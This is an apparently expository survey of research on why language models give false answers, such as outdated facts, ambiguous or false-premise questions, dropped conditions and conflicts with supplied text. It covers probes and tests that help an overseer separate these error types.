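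To diagnose a recall failure, the overseer should compare candidate answers. If a model names A as the chair in 2022 but has stored B, A's score alone may look normal because A once chaired the company. Scoring both A and B as answers to the same question makes the probe more likely to catch the error, but the overseer has to think of B first. If B scores higher, it is worth rewording the question before looking up the answer.

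A misreading is probably hard to detect this way, because a model that confuses the company with the similarly named firm and names E is recalling a real fact about that firm. This is a guess based on how the probes treat associated errors, since nobody in these experiments labelled misreadings separately.

Learned falsehoods should also look like ordinary recall unless the model has learned the correction too, as it may have for the myths in TruthfulQA. Outdated answers should look like ordinary recall as well. If the model names B as a company's current chair and its training data ended before C took over, its hidden states contain nothing that could make C score higher. They might still show that a company's chair can change, but a probe would have to learn this from facts that have changed, rather than from true and false statements.

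A low score alone doesn't identify the cause of a false answer. Even the WACK probes, which were trained to separate ignorance from errors on known facts, often failed to separate them. A low score for D makes confabulation more likely, especially if the company is obscure and the name changes between samples. A high score for a false answer suggests a cause that leaves recall intact, which an overseer can check for by consulting a dated source or rereading the question.

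## Answers that used to be true

A model that names a company's former chair as the current one can answer as fluently as when it is right, because its training data named that person as chair many times. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026), which uses "confabulation" for any fluent but incorrect content, gives a real example. When asked who the US president was, Qwen2.5-7B answered "Joe Biden", which was true when its training data ended. The paper lists scores for five candidate first tokens, and among those five, "Joe" would get about 98% of the probability and "Donald" almost none.

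Semantic entropy and other checks for hesitation therefore have little to detect. To recognise that the answer is out of date, an overseer needs to know when the model's knowledge of the subject ends and whether the fact has changed since.

### Why one model can have several cutoffs

Developers usually publish a single training cutoff, but *LLMLagBench* (2025) points out that even a declared date is hard to interpret. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) showed why by measuring a model's "effective cutoff" for a source, which is the date of the version of that source the model matches best. This date can differ from one source to another.

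For Wikipedia, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited pages from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured each model's perplexity on the opening of every version:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Here $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to token $t$ given the tokens before it. Text that resembles the training data has low perplexity. The month with the lowest average perplexity is the effective cutoff.

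Models trained only on the Pile, an open collection of text, best matched Wikipedia as it stood in March 2020. The Pile's copy of Wikipedia dated from that month, and its makers had included it three times. But the RedPajama models best matched Wikipedia from mid-2019, even though their training data included a copy from March 2023. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in that data came from versions older than 2023.

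Cheng and colleagues found two causes. A web crawl from 2023 contains many pages that someone copied from Wikipedia years earlier, and developers' tools for removing duplicates miss copies that differ slightly. The makers of one Falcon model excluded wikipedia.org, but the model still matched Wikipedia from around January 2020 because other sites had reproduced its articles. On New York Times articles, by contrast, the models' perplexity began to rise at about the stated cutoff, since a new news article doesn't replace an old one.

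A model may name A as a company's current chair even though B took over in 2021 and the training data runs to 2023. If most copies of the company's page in that data predate 2021, the model may associate the post more strongly with A. The answer is outdated, but the error may also be a recall failure, because B's name was in the training data.

### Where models handle dates

A model can store several holders of the same post and select one by date. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, traced the components that do this, using prompts such as "In 2004, the president of South Korea was". They found a few attention heads, which they call temporal heads, that mattered for facts that change over time but not for facts that stay the same. The table shows the average probability of the correct answer before and after they switched these heads off.

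| Model | Heads switched off | Facts that change | Facts that don't change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 29.7% → 25.6% | 61.8% → 61.7% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 1 | 22.4% → 19.8% | 62.7% → 62.6% |
| Phi-3 mini | 1 | 35.4% → 26.0% | 59.8% → 60.6% |

Without these heads, Llama 2 often named a president from a different year. The heads also responded, more weakly, to indirect dates such as "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens". In one test, the researchers copied a head's activity from prompts where the model had the year right and added it to a prompt where it had the year wrong. The answer changed from Vladimir Putin to the correct one, Dmitry Medvedev.

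Without the heads, the models kept most of their ability to recall dated facts, so other components must also contribute to it. The circuit analysis also covered only a handful of people, countries and companies. Still, the results suggest how a model that has stored both A and B could name the wrong one for 2022.

### Sorting answers against a dated record

*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) studies changes after a model's training cutoff. It uses the dated histories of 1,342 facts from Wikidata, a public database, about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies. Each of its 3,511 questions about these facts names a year between 2010 and 2026 in which the same person or organisation held the position all year.

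Let $a^*(\phi, t)$ be the recorded answer to fact $\phi$ at time $t$, let $\tau_\theta$ be the cutoff of model $\theta$, and let $t_{\text{now}}$ be the date of the database copy, April 2026. A fact has drifted if

$$a^*(\phi, \tau_\theta) \neq a^*(\phi, t_{\text{now}})$$

Whether a fact has drifted depends on the model's cutoff, but not on whether the model ever learned the fact. The researchers combined this label with the model's answer to get five categories. The table shows them for the question "Who chairs the company in 2026?", to which the right answer is C.

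| Model's cutoff | Answer | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A | Stale recall |
| 2023 | B | Obsolete-current |
| 2023 | D | Confabulation |
| 2025 | C | Stable-correct |
| 2025 | A or B | Anachronism |

Naming either A or B is a stale answer in the ordinary sense. But the paper's "stale recall" covers only people who had left the post before the cutoff. B, the most typical stale answer, is classed as "obsolete-current" instead.

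The paper uses "confabulation" for any answer about a drifted fact that matches nobody on record. This category would include E, whom the model named because it confused two companies, and a name the model learned from a misprint. Elbadry and colleagues acknowledge that gaps in the database and unrecognised spellings could also put a real holder in this category.

### A probe for change

The researchers trained a linear probe, which they call the drift probe, on the hidden state at the first token of a model's answer to predict whether a fact had drifted. They put all questions about the same fact in the same set, either training or test, so that the probe could not rely on having memorised the fact's label.

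Most questions about drifted facts concern years after the cutoff, so a probe could also do well just by recognising "2025". To limit this, the researchers trained and tested the probe again using only questions about years after each model's cutoff. The table shows the AUROC before and after this change, along with the AUROC of a second probe, the provenance probe, which separates stale recall from confabulation.

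| Model | Cutoff | Drift, all years | Drift, later years only | Provenance | Stale recalls in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Sep 2022 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 190 |
| Mistral 7B | Sep 2023 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dec 2023 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Jun 2024 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 18 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Jun 2024 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Jun 2024 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 41 |

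Restricting the years doesn't completely remove the shortcut. According to the paper's appendix, a question counts as drifted if whoever held the post in the year it names took over after the cutoff, so a question about 2026 is more likely to count as drifted than one about 2024. But the year can't explain most of the result, because the average AUROC fell only from 0.92 to 0.88 when the researchers removed temporal wording from the questions.

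The probe also responded to more than old names. In every model, it scored stale recalls higher than anachronisms, although both name a former holder.

### What the older methods missed

Methods designed to detect uncertainty or falsehood, including semantic entropy and truthfulness probes, had average AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.56 when used to detect drift. This sounds like strong evidence that stale answers escape such checks, but part of it may come from the design. A detector of false answers can identify drifted facts only if the model usually answers correctly about the others. Suppose all answers about drifted facts are wrong, and the model is right about a share $p$ of the rest. A perfect detector of false answers would then have an AUROC for drift of

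$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{p}{2}$$

By the paper's counts, which cover all years, $p$ was 8% to 24%, so even a perfect detector would have scored only 0.54 to 0.62.

A second comparison mostly avoids this problem, because it includes only answers that name someone in the fact's recorded history. When each method could flag 20% of these answers, the drift probe caught 66% of the stale ones, averaged over four models. The best alternative caught 34%, and semantic entropy caught 22%, about as many as random selection would.

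The models' uncertainty still helped detect some stale recalls. An entropy threshold at the 80th percentile caught 45% of them. About 31% of stale recalls had lower entropy than the median correct answer, compared with the 50% expected if the models were equally sure of both. Models may be less certain of stale recalls than of other stale answers, since a model that names A has often seen B's name too.

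Elbadry and colleagues also compared the drift probe's direction with those of probes for correctness and uncertainty. The directions were nearly perpendicular, with absolute cosines of at most 0.09 and a median of 0.025. That alone is weak evidence that the signals are separate, because two random directions in Llama 2's 4,096-dimensional hidden states would also be nearly perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of about 0.01. As a better test, they removed both directions from the hidden states and retrained the drift probe, which changed its AUROC by at most 0.002. Removing ten correctness directions changed it by at most 0.006. The probe therefore doesn't depend on a simple linear signal of error or doubt.

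### Stale or made up?

The provenance probe distinguishes outdated names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99, a task at which most other methods fail. The researchers trained and tested it only on stale recalls (A) and confabulations (D), and nobody has shown that it separates B from D. The lowest figure, for Qwen2.5, has a margin of error of about 0.11 either way because the dataset contains only 18 stale recalls from that model.

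The probe might also be detecting familiarity. A model can name a former chair only if it has stored something about the company, but many invented names probably concern companies it has stored little about. Earlier experiments showed that hidden states distinguish familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones fairly well. If the provenance probe relies on the same signal, it could mistake an invented chair of a famous company for a former one. Testing the probe on companies of similar prominence would help settle this.

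### How could a model register a change it never saw?

Training data that ends before C's appointment can't include the fact that C replaced B, but it can contain signs that a change was likely. For example, Tom Wolf was governor of Pennsylvania when Llama 2's training data ended in September 2022, but he couldn't run again that November. A model could have stored both facts and still name Wolf when asked who was governor in 2024.

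The simplest sign is how often a post changes hands. Elbadry and colleagues tested this with a baseline that uses no information from the model:

$$s = 1 - e^{-\rho\,(t_q - \tau_\theta)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the number of changes per year before the cutoff, and $t_q$ is the year in the question. If a company changed its chair twice in the ten years before a 2023 cutoff, then $\rho = 0.2$, and a question about 2026 gets a score of $1 - e^{-0.6} \approx 0.45$.

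This baseline had an AUROC of 0.71 on facts with at least one recorded change before the cutoff, better than any method based on uncertainty or correctness. The drift probe reached 0.91 on the same questions. It also beat the baseline within each of the four kinds of fact, so it can't just have learned that coaches change more often than owners. On the 8% of questions about facts with no earlier change, the baseline performed at chance, while the probe scored 0.78.

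The probe therefore uses more than the past rate of change, but the baseline leaves out other clues. It gives the same score to a chair appointed last month and one who has served for ten years, and it ignores fixed terms, retirement ages and announced departures. The probe could be using how long the last known holder had served.

Prominence is a less likely explanation. The researchers divided the facts into four groups by how often the holders' names appeared near a date or a word such as "former" in Dolma, an open collection of training text. The probe did well within every group, so it must be doing more than separating prominent facts from obscure ones. Its AUROC rose from 0.78 in the group with the fewest such mentions to 0.95 in the group with the most, as one would expect if it draws on clues about dates in the training data. However, Dolma is only a stand-in for the models' real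 training data.

The researchers' strongest argument that the signal depends on the model comes from giving two models the same questions. Each question was about a fact that changed after the earlier model's cutoff but before the later one's. The earlier model's probe gave the higher score in 97.5% to 99.8% of comparisons. No fixed property of the questions can explain this, because both models received the same words.

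However, time in office could explain it. The earlier model learned about a chair whose term was about to end, while the later one learned about a chair who had just started. A probe that measures length of service would score the earlier model higher.

The test may also include facts used to train the probes. The researchers compared one pair of models, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on 985 questions, but a held-out fifth of Llama 2's questions about later years would contain only about 400. Each probe would already have learned which label to give for facts in the training set.

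Unforeseeable changes would make a cleaner test. If a company's chair dies suddenly after the cutoff, earlier text contains no sign of it. If the probe still scored that company higher than a similar company whose chair stayed, it would mean that either the training data extends past the stated cutoff or the test leaks the answer. Until someone runs such a test, the most plausible reading is that the probe estimates whether an answer is likely to have gone out of date.

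### How far the probe carries over

The probe partly generalizes to relations it was not trained on. The researchers extended the dataset to 18 relations, including honours, sports and corporate structure. When they trained the probe on 17 relations and tested it on the one left out, the average AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.88 when training covered all 18. A probe trained on only the original four relations scored 0.79 on the other 14.

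When the researchers repeated the training as if they knew each cutoff only to within a year either way, discarding facts whose label became ambiguous, the AUROC fell slightly, from 0.88 to 0.84. But Cheng and colleagues found that effective cutoffs could be more than three years earlier than the newest data, well outside that range.

All six models have 2 to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs between 2022 and 2024. No comparable test covers the much larger models of 2026.

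### Whether the signal affects the answer

A model can name B even when its hidden states contain a sign that B may have left. To investigate why, Elbadry and colleagues ran three tests of how the answer forms.

They first traced the effect of the year by taking pairs of questions that differed only in the year and had different correct answers, then copying hidden states from the run on one question to the run on the other. In the early layers, copying the state at the year alone changed the preferred answer. In later layers, the information had moved to the subject's name in Llama 2 and Mistral, and to the last token in the other four models. This is consistent with attention heads carrying dates to the place where the model selects a name.

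Second, they measured how much each MLP layer contributed to the score of the chosen name. The pattern across layers was nearly the same for stale recalls and confabulations, with an average correlation of 0.94. This helps explain why it is so hard to tell from the output which of the two occurred.

Third, they tried steering the models along a direction found by subtracting the average hidden state behind stable-correct answers from the average behind stale recalls. Adding this direction to Llama 2's hidden states lowered the outdated holder's score by 3.5 but raised the current holder's by only 0.03. Removing the direction changed none of Llama 2's 300 test answers and fewer than 10% of the answers from the other models tested.

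The steering direction barely overlaps with the drift probe's direction. The third test therefore shows that the hidden states can shift a model's answer from one holder to another. It doesn't show that the model uses the drift signal. An overseer can still treat the signal as a warning without assuming that the model "knows" its answer is out of date.

### Checking one answer in five

The researchers simulated an overseer who can look up only 20% of the answers. When the overseer used the drift probe's score to choose which answers to check, 63% of the stale facts were among them. The figure was 49% using the past rate of change, 45% using the entropy of the answer's first token, 29% using a correctness probe and 24% using semantic entropy. With first-token entropy, the overseer had to check 29% of the answers to reach the same overall accuracy as with the drift probe at 20%.

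The simulation assumes that every lookup returns the right answer. Its figures also fit poorly with the rest of the paper, because the reported accuracy implies that the models were right about 65% of the time before any checking, far more often than the paper's counts suggest. If 65% is correct, the older methods had more room to succeed than the earlier calculation allows, and their near-chance results are stronger evidence that they are weak.

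The 49% may matter most in practice, because an overseer needs only a dated list of past holders to calculate how often a post changes, while the drift probe requires access to the model's hidden states. For posts with no recorded change, the list doesn't help, and the probe's lead over first-token entropy also shrinks to four percentage points (48% against 44%).

### Outdated and invented answers in one error rate

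Public tests of chatbots rarely separate outdated answers from other errors. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on one such test before the US midterm elections. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) gives the results from the nonprofit that commissioned the test. In an October sample from seven AI services, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were "outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact", and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

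Suppose two chatbots each give a wrong registration deadline 14% of the time. One usually gives the deadline from the last election, and the other usually makes up a date. They would get the same score. Newer information would correct the first, but it might do little for the second if that chatbot doesn't use what it finds. The testers could separate many of these cases by comparing each wrong date with the rules for earlier elections, as Elbadry and colleagues did when they compared names with those of past holders.

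Other election tests also group outdated answers with other errors. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) scored "accuracy and timeliness" as one measure across 2,400 responses from six models. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported a study that found nearly a third of voting answers "incomplete or outdated", so that figure includes omissions too.

A chatbot that searches the web can give an outdated answer because it retrieved an old page, regardless of its training cutoff. It may also retrieve a page that is wrong. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) analysed more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots produced for the Washington Post. The errors included a Missouri Senate race that wasn't on the ballot. Many of the mistakes came from websites that contained false information and seemed to have used AI to produce it. In those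 cases, the chatbot may have repeated its source faithfully, so an overseer would have to check the cited page before blaming the model's memory.

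## Misread questions and misread text

A chatbot given the right page can still give a wrong answer, because it misuses the text or answers a question the user didn't ask. The table shows four ways this could happen with a company that B chaired until 2024 and C has chaired since.

| Form of misreading | What the user asks | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing one sense of an ambiguous question | "Who chairs the company?", when two firms share the name | E, who chairs the other firm |
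| Accepting a false premise | "Why did B resign in 2022?" | An invented reason |
| Dropping or inventing a condition | "Apart from B, who has chaired the company since 2022?" | B |
| Overriding supplied text with memory | "According to this article, who chairs the company?", when the article names C | B |

In the last row, B looks like an ordinary stale answer, but the article contained the correction and the model didn't use it.

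### When a question has more than one meaning

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, trained a linear probe on hidden states to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. They took ambiguous questions from AmbigQA and SituatedQA and matched them with fuller versions that have one meaning. For example, "Who was the president in 1989?" became a question about the president of Russia. They averaged the hidden states across all the tokens in each question and gave the result to the probe, which was right 91% to 97% of the time in three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

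They then added random noise to the hidden-state coordinates with the largest weights in the probe. Disturbing just one coordinate in Mistral 7B or Gemma 7B, or three in Llama 3.1 8B, made the probe's accuracy fall sharply. The same coordinates stood out in both datasets. Zhang and colleagues call them "ambiguity-encoding neurons", although they are entries in the hidden state rather than units inside an MLP.

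To test whether these coordinates affect behaviour, the researchers selected 500 ambiguous questions per dataset that each model had answered directly, then steered the model on those questions. The table shows how often the steered model declined to answer or asked for clarification.

| Model | Coordinates changed | AmbigQA | AmbigQA, whole hidden state | SituatedQA | SituatedQA, whole hidden state |
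|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 52% | 63% | 50% | 93% |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 18% | 69% | 24% | 74% |
| Gemma 7B | 1 | 13% | 54% | 12% | 57% |

Steering in the opposite direction made Llama answer 53% to 56% of the questions it had originally declined, and the other two models answer 17% to 23% of theirs.

The steering may not have changed how the models interpreted the questions. The researchers derived the steering direction by comparing ambiguous questions that a model had declined with clear ones, so it could represent a tendency to decline as well as ambiguity.

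Question length could also explain part of the probe's success, because the clear versions are usually longer. Many language models have a few coordinates with enormous values at the first token and ordinary values elsewhere. If such a coordinate has the value $M$ at the first token and roughly zero at the others, its average over a question of $T$ tokens is

$$\bar{h} \approx \frac{M}{T}$$

This is $M/8$ for an eight-token question and $M/12$ for a twelve-token one, so a single coordinate could separate short questions from long ones without representing anything about their meaning. That would fit the small number of coordinates involved and the finding that the probe's accuracy levelled off before layer 5. The probes also correctly classed 89% to 98% of 1,000 TriviaQA questions as clear, but those questions tend to be long. Comparing the probe with a simple token count would show how much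 length matters.

Even a probe that detects ambiguity would probably miss it when two firms share a name. "Who was the president in 1989?" is clearly missing a country, but a question that gives a company's full name looks complete to anyone who doesn't know that another firm has the same name.

### Dropped and invented conditions

A model can also understand every word of a question and still fail to apply one of its conditions. In *Beyond Facts*, Hao, Yu and You (2025) call this "intent hallucination" and divide it into omission, where the model ignores part of the request, and misinterpretation, where it responds to something that isn't in the request. When they asked GPT-4o for three Spanish explorers who had sailed around the world, its list included Ferdinand Magellan, who was Portuguese.

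The FaithQA benchmark has 20,068 queries. The omission tasks ask for lists of facts, stories or poems that meet several conditions. The misinterpretation tasks ask the model to work with several texts, one of which the researchers have removed. A good response points out the missing text instead of carrying on.

To score a response, GPT-4o first breaks the query into separate constraints and sorts them into three groups. Mandatory constraints cover the subject, action, time and place. Important ones cover quantities and qualifiers, and optional ones cover anything else, such as exclusions. GPT-4o then judges whether the response meets each constraint. If $K_g$ is the set of constraints in group $g$, $\alpha_g$ is the weight of that group, and $S(k)$ is 1 when the response meets constraint $k$ and 0 otherwise, the constraint score is

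$$CS = 10 \times \frac{\sum_g \alpha_g \sum_{k \in K_g} S(k)}{\sum_g \alpha_g\,|K_g|}$$

Suppose a user asks for three people who chaired a company before 2024, excluding its founders. The post and the date are mandatory, the number is important, and the exclusion is optional. If these levels have weights of 3, 2 and 1, chosen for illustration, the total is $3 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 9$. A response that includes a founder but meets every other constraint scores $10 \times 8/9 \approx 8.9$. The average score can therefore be high even when a model has ignored the one condition the user cared about. Measuring the share of responses that score 10 avoids this problem.

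| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing facts that meet every condition | 49% | 57% | 37% | 20% |
| Writing a story | 38% | 29% | 34% | 8% |
| Writing a poem | 40% | 51% | 60% | 7% |
| Judging a response, one input missing | 9% | 7% | 29% | 23% |
| Relating three articles, one missing | 12% | 7% | 15% | 22% |
| Summarising three articles, one missing | 6% | 4% | 9% | 11% |

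The models rarely handled missing text well. Some invented the missing article, and others changed the task. For example, when the user's query was missing, a model might assess how well the response summarised the article instead of how well it answered the query.

These are all 2024 models. The newer ones that Şenol and colleagues tested nearly always declined to answer when the passage with the answer was blacked out. The two tests also differ in that a blacked-out passage is easier to spot than an absent article, and a perfect constraint score requires more than declining to answer.

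Hao and colleagues report that performance fell as the number of conditions grew, but the pattern has exceptions. On lists of cultural facts, Llama 3 70B gave perfect responses to 48% of queries with up to four conditions and 66% of those with more.

People also graded 1,000 responses. The constraint score was much closer to their grades than a single overall score from a model was, with a mean squared error of 0.50 compared with 4.72. This comparison overstates the constraint score's advantage, because the graders had to calculate their scores from the same kind of breakdown into constraints.

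Fact-checking won't reliably catch these errors. Depending on the model and topic, 14% to 98% of the flawed factual responses contained only accurate statements. A list of real explorers with correct dates can pass a fact check even if one of them isn't of the nationality the question asked for.

An answer that breaks a condition in the question doesn't prove that the model misread the question, either. The model might have lacked the fact that Magellan was Portuguese, or learned falsely that he was Spanish. GPT-4o's response included the fact that Magellan was born in Portugal but sailed under the Spanish flag, so the model had the information and applied the condition too loosely. When the response contains no such clue, the overseer can ask about the condition separately ("What nationality was Magellan?"). A correct reply suggests that the model had stored the fact but failed to apply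 it.

### Questions that rest on a false premise

If B stayed until 2024, the question "Why did B resign in 2022?" has a false premise, and a model that gives a reason for the resignation has accepted it. Wagner (2026) argues in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* that this error differs from getting an ordinary question wrong, and that detecting it requires a different signal.

Wagner first tested five chat models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on SelfAware, a benchmark of answerable and unanswerable questions. Each question fell into one of three cases: the model answered correctly, it answered an answerable question wrongly, or the question was unanswerable. Wagner then trained simple classifiers on two kinds of signal: the model's confidence in its answer, based on its token probabilities, and the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

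The table shows the average scores for Gemma 2 2B, rescaled so that the two columns have comparable units.

| Case | Answer confidence | Answerability score from hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Wrong answer to an answerable question | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable question | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Answer confidence separates correct answers from both wrong answers to answerable questions and answers to unanswerable ones, but it barely distinguishes the last two. Low confidence could therefore mean that the model doesn't know the answer or that no answer exists. The answerability score separates unanswerable questions from answerable ones, but it differs little between right and wrong answers.

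The training labels could have caused part of this pattern, because they put right and wrong answers to answerable questions in the same class. To check, Wagner trained new classifiers without the wrong answers. These classifiers still grouped the wrong answers with the correct ones, and separated the wrong answers from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98.

### Real user questions are harder

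SelfAware makes the task too easy because its unanswerable questions come from different sources from the answerable ones and often sound different. Many are philosophical. A classifier given only the words of each question reached an AUROC of 0.87.

Wagner therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a collection of questions from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum. About a quarter of the questions rest on a false premise, and the rest come from the same period. The test used 500 of each kind. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five models.

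| Signal | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Words of the question only | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Answer confidence | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer | 0.59–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is false | not tested | 0.43–0.67 |

The hidden states still contained more information than the words alone, but most of the near-perfect score on SelfAware came from the benchmark's design. A difference-of-means direction did slightly better on CREPE, at 0.74 to 0.78. Probes trained on SelfAware scored 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE, so the two tests share some of the signal.

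Answer confidence is sometimes useful. In Gemma 2 2B, it distinguished questions about invented countries from questions about real ones with an AUROC of 0.90, because the invented names lowered the model's confidence. But the false premises in CREPE usually involve familiar things, so the models answer fluently.

A probe that flags a false premise doesn't show why the model accepted it. The model may never have learned when B left, so it had no knowledge that contradicted the premise. Or it may have stored the date and failed to apply it, as people do when they answer the question about Moses and the ark. To find out which, the overseer can ask when B left, without mentioning a resignation in 2022. If the model answers "2024", it knew the date and the false premise misled it.

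### Telling a model to check the premise

Telling a model to point out any false assumption instead of answering can make it challenge sound questions too. Wagner tested this instruction on Llama 3.1 8B with 120 false-premise questions and 120 sound ones from CREPE. Under an ordinary prompt, the model never explicitly challenged a false premise. With the instruction, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound questions. In one case it objected that "Neosporin is not an antibiotic", which is untrue. Qwen2.5 7B did worse, challenging 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions.

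Wagner then used the hidden-state probe to choose which questions got the instruction. With about a third of the questions selected, Llama challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. With the same number selected at random, it challenged 26% and 20%, respectively.

False premises made up half of this test but only about a quarter of CREPE, and the difference matters in practice. At CREPE's rate, the share of Llama's challenges that would be justified is

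$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.42}{0.25 \times 0.42 + 0.75 \times 0.14} = 0.50$$

Without the probe, the figure is about 30%. The probe is a clear improvement, but half of the challenges would still target sound questions.

A model can rightly challenge a false premise but give a false correction. Wagner used an automatic check to compare the challenges with CREPE's corrections. Under the instruction, 47% of Llama's responses to false premises passed, as did 61% of Qwen's. Some of the responses that failed were correct but worded differently from CREPE's, while others replaced the false premise with another false claim.

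### Two thresholds instead of one

Because the two signals measure different things, Wagner proposes a separate threshold for each. The model gives its answer only if

$$s_{\text{answerable}} \geq \tau_1 \quad \text{and} \quad s_{\text{confident}} \geq \tau_2$$

A low answerability score points to a problem with the question. A high answerability score with low confidence suggests that the question is sound but the model's answer may be wrong. Combining the two scores would lose this distinction.

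Wagner set two limits: the model could answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions, and could give at most 50% of the wrong answers it would otherwise have given. He chose the thresholds on one part of the SelfAware data, then counted failures on another part and calculated how high the true rate could plausibly be. If the model answers none of $n$ unanswerable questions, the 95% upper bound on the rate is

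$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For $n = 41$, this comes to 7%, comfortably within the limit.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the two thresholds met both limits and let through 12 of 16 correct answers in a final test. A threshold on answer confidence alone let through 5, and a learned combination of the two signals let through 13, only one more than the two thresholds. On Qwen2.5 14B, the two thresholds let through 8 of 17 correct answers. The detailed results show that a threshold on answerability alone also met both limits on that model, letting through 6, although Wagner describes the two thresholds as the only method that did.

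The two thresholds failed on the other three models, and success depended on how Wagner divided the data. Over 100 random divisions, Llama met both limits 68 times, and three of the other models met them 18 to 32 times. The 50% limit on wrong answers is also lenient, but Wagner couldn't certify a stricter one, partly because each check included only about 20 wrong answers.

### Stored facts against supplied text

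When a user supplies an article, the model has two possible sources for its answer. Attention can copy a name from the article, while the MLPs can add a name that the model stored during training. The equation for hidden states shows how these contributions compete. Let $u_C$ and $u_B$ be the output weights for the names C and B. Leaving out a final rescaling step, the difference between their scores at the last token is

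$$s_C - s_B \approx (u_C - u_B)\cdot\Big(h^{(0)} + \sum_l a^{(l)} + \sum_l m^{(l)}\Big)$$

If the article names C but the model has stored B, the attention terms $a^{(l)}$ may favour C while the MLP terms $m^{(l)}$ favour B. The model gives whichever name has the higher total.

Sun, Zang and colleagues studied this competition in *ReDeEP* (2025). Jeripity Venkata's *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) summarises their findings as two ways models go wrong. Attention heads that should copy from the text fail to retain what they attended to, or MLPs add too much stored knowledge and overwrite the information from the text. The division isn't strict, since other researchers have found attention heads that mainly carry stored facts.

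Attention can also prevent a model from recalling the stored fact. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) tested models that accept both text and images. They gave each model a statement that contradicted a fact it had stored about a person, building or artwork, then asked about that subject. The models generally followed the statement more often when the question named the subject than when it showed a picture. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma 3 12B gave its stored answer 2% of the time if the building was named and 83% of the time if it was pictured. The gap varied widely, and Gemma 3 27B had almost none.

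Two interventions suggest why:

- Switching off early and middle MLPs at the subject's tokens moved the answers about pictures towards the supplied statement. It had much less effect when the subject was named in text.
- Blocking attention from a written name to the statement moved the answers towards stored facts. Most of this shift disappeared when the researchers restored the MLPs' original outputs.

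When the subject is a written name, attention to the conflicting statement seems to suppress the MLPs before they add the stored fact. A model takes more layers to identify a subject from a picture, and by then the MLPs have already added the stored fact. The model can therefore give the stored answer even if it has processed the statement correctly, because it detects the conflict too late. Step-by-step reasoning did little to reduce the difference between names and pictures.

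### Removing or swapping the passage

An overseer can test which source produced an answer without looking inside the model. The simplest way is to ask again without the article, then with an edited version that names someone else. If the original article names C, for example, the edited one could name an invented person, X.

| No article | Original article | Edited article | Likely source of the answer to the original |
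|---|---|---|---|
| B | C | X | The article |
| B | B | B | Stored knowledge, which overrides the article |
| B | G, the finance director named in the article | G | A misreading of the article |
| C | C | C | Stored knowledge, which happens to agree with the article |

The edits have to be thorough. If the overseer changes only the name, the rest of the article may still describe C's career, and the model may disregard the new name because it doesn't fit. Jeripity Venkata uses this to explain why two earlier studies got different results. In one, models kept their stored answers 47% of the time. In the other, which used fluent passages written to support the false answer, models answered from the text 96% of the time.

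Instructions matter even more. Jeripity Venkata gave five models a one-sentence false statement before each of 450 factual questions. In another condition, each model answered the question first, then saw the statement presented as a new source that contradicted its answer. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata also told the models which source to use. The table shows how often the models gave the false answer.

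| Model | Statement, then question | After giving its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 100% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 100% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 100% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 100% | 71% |

A swap test therefore has to keep the original instructions and conversation. If the overseer adds "use only this document", the model may follow an article it overrode the first time. The subject's popularity also affects how often the model changes its answer. After giving its own answer, Claude switched to the false one on 95% of the least popular subjects and 72% of the most popular.

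These rates don't measure how often text overrides a correct memory. When given no statement, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so in many cases there was no correct memory to override.

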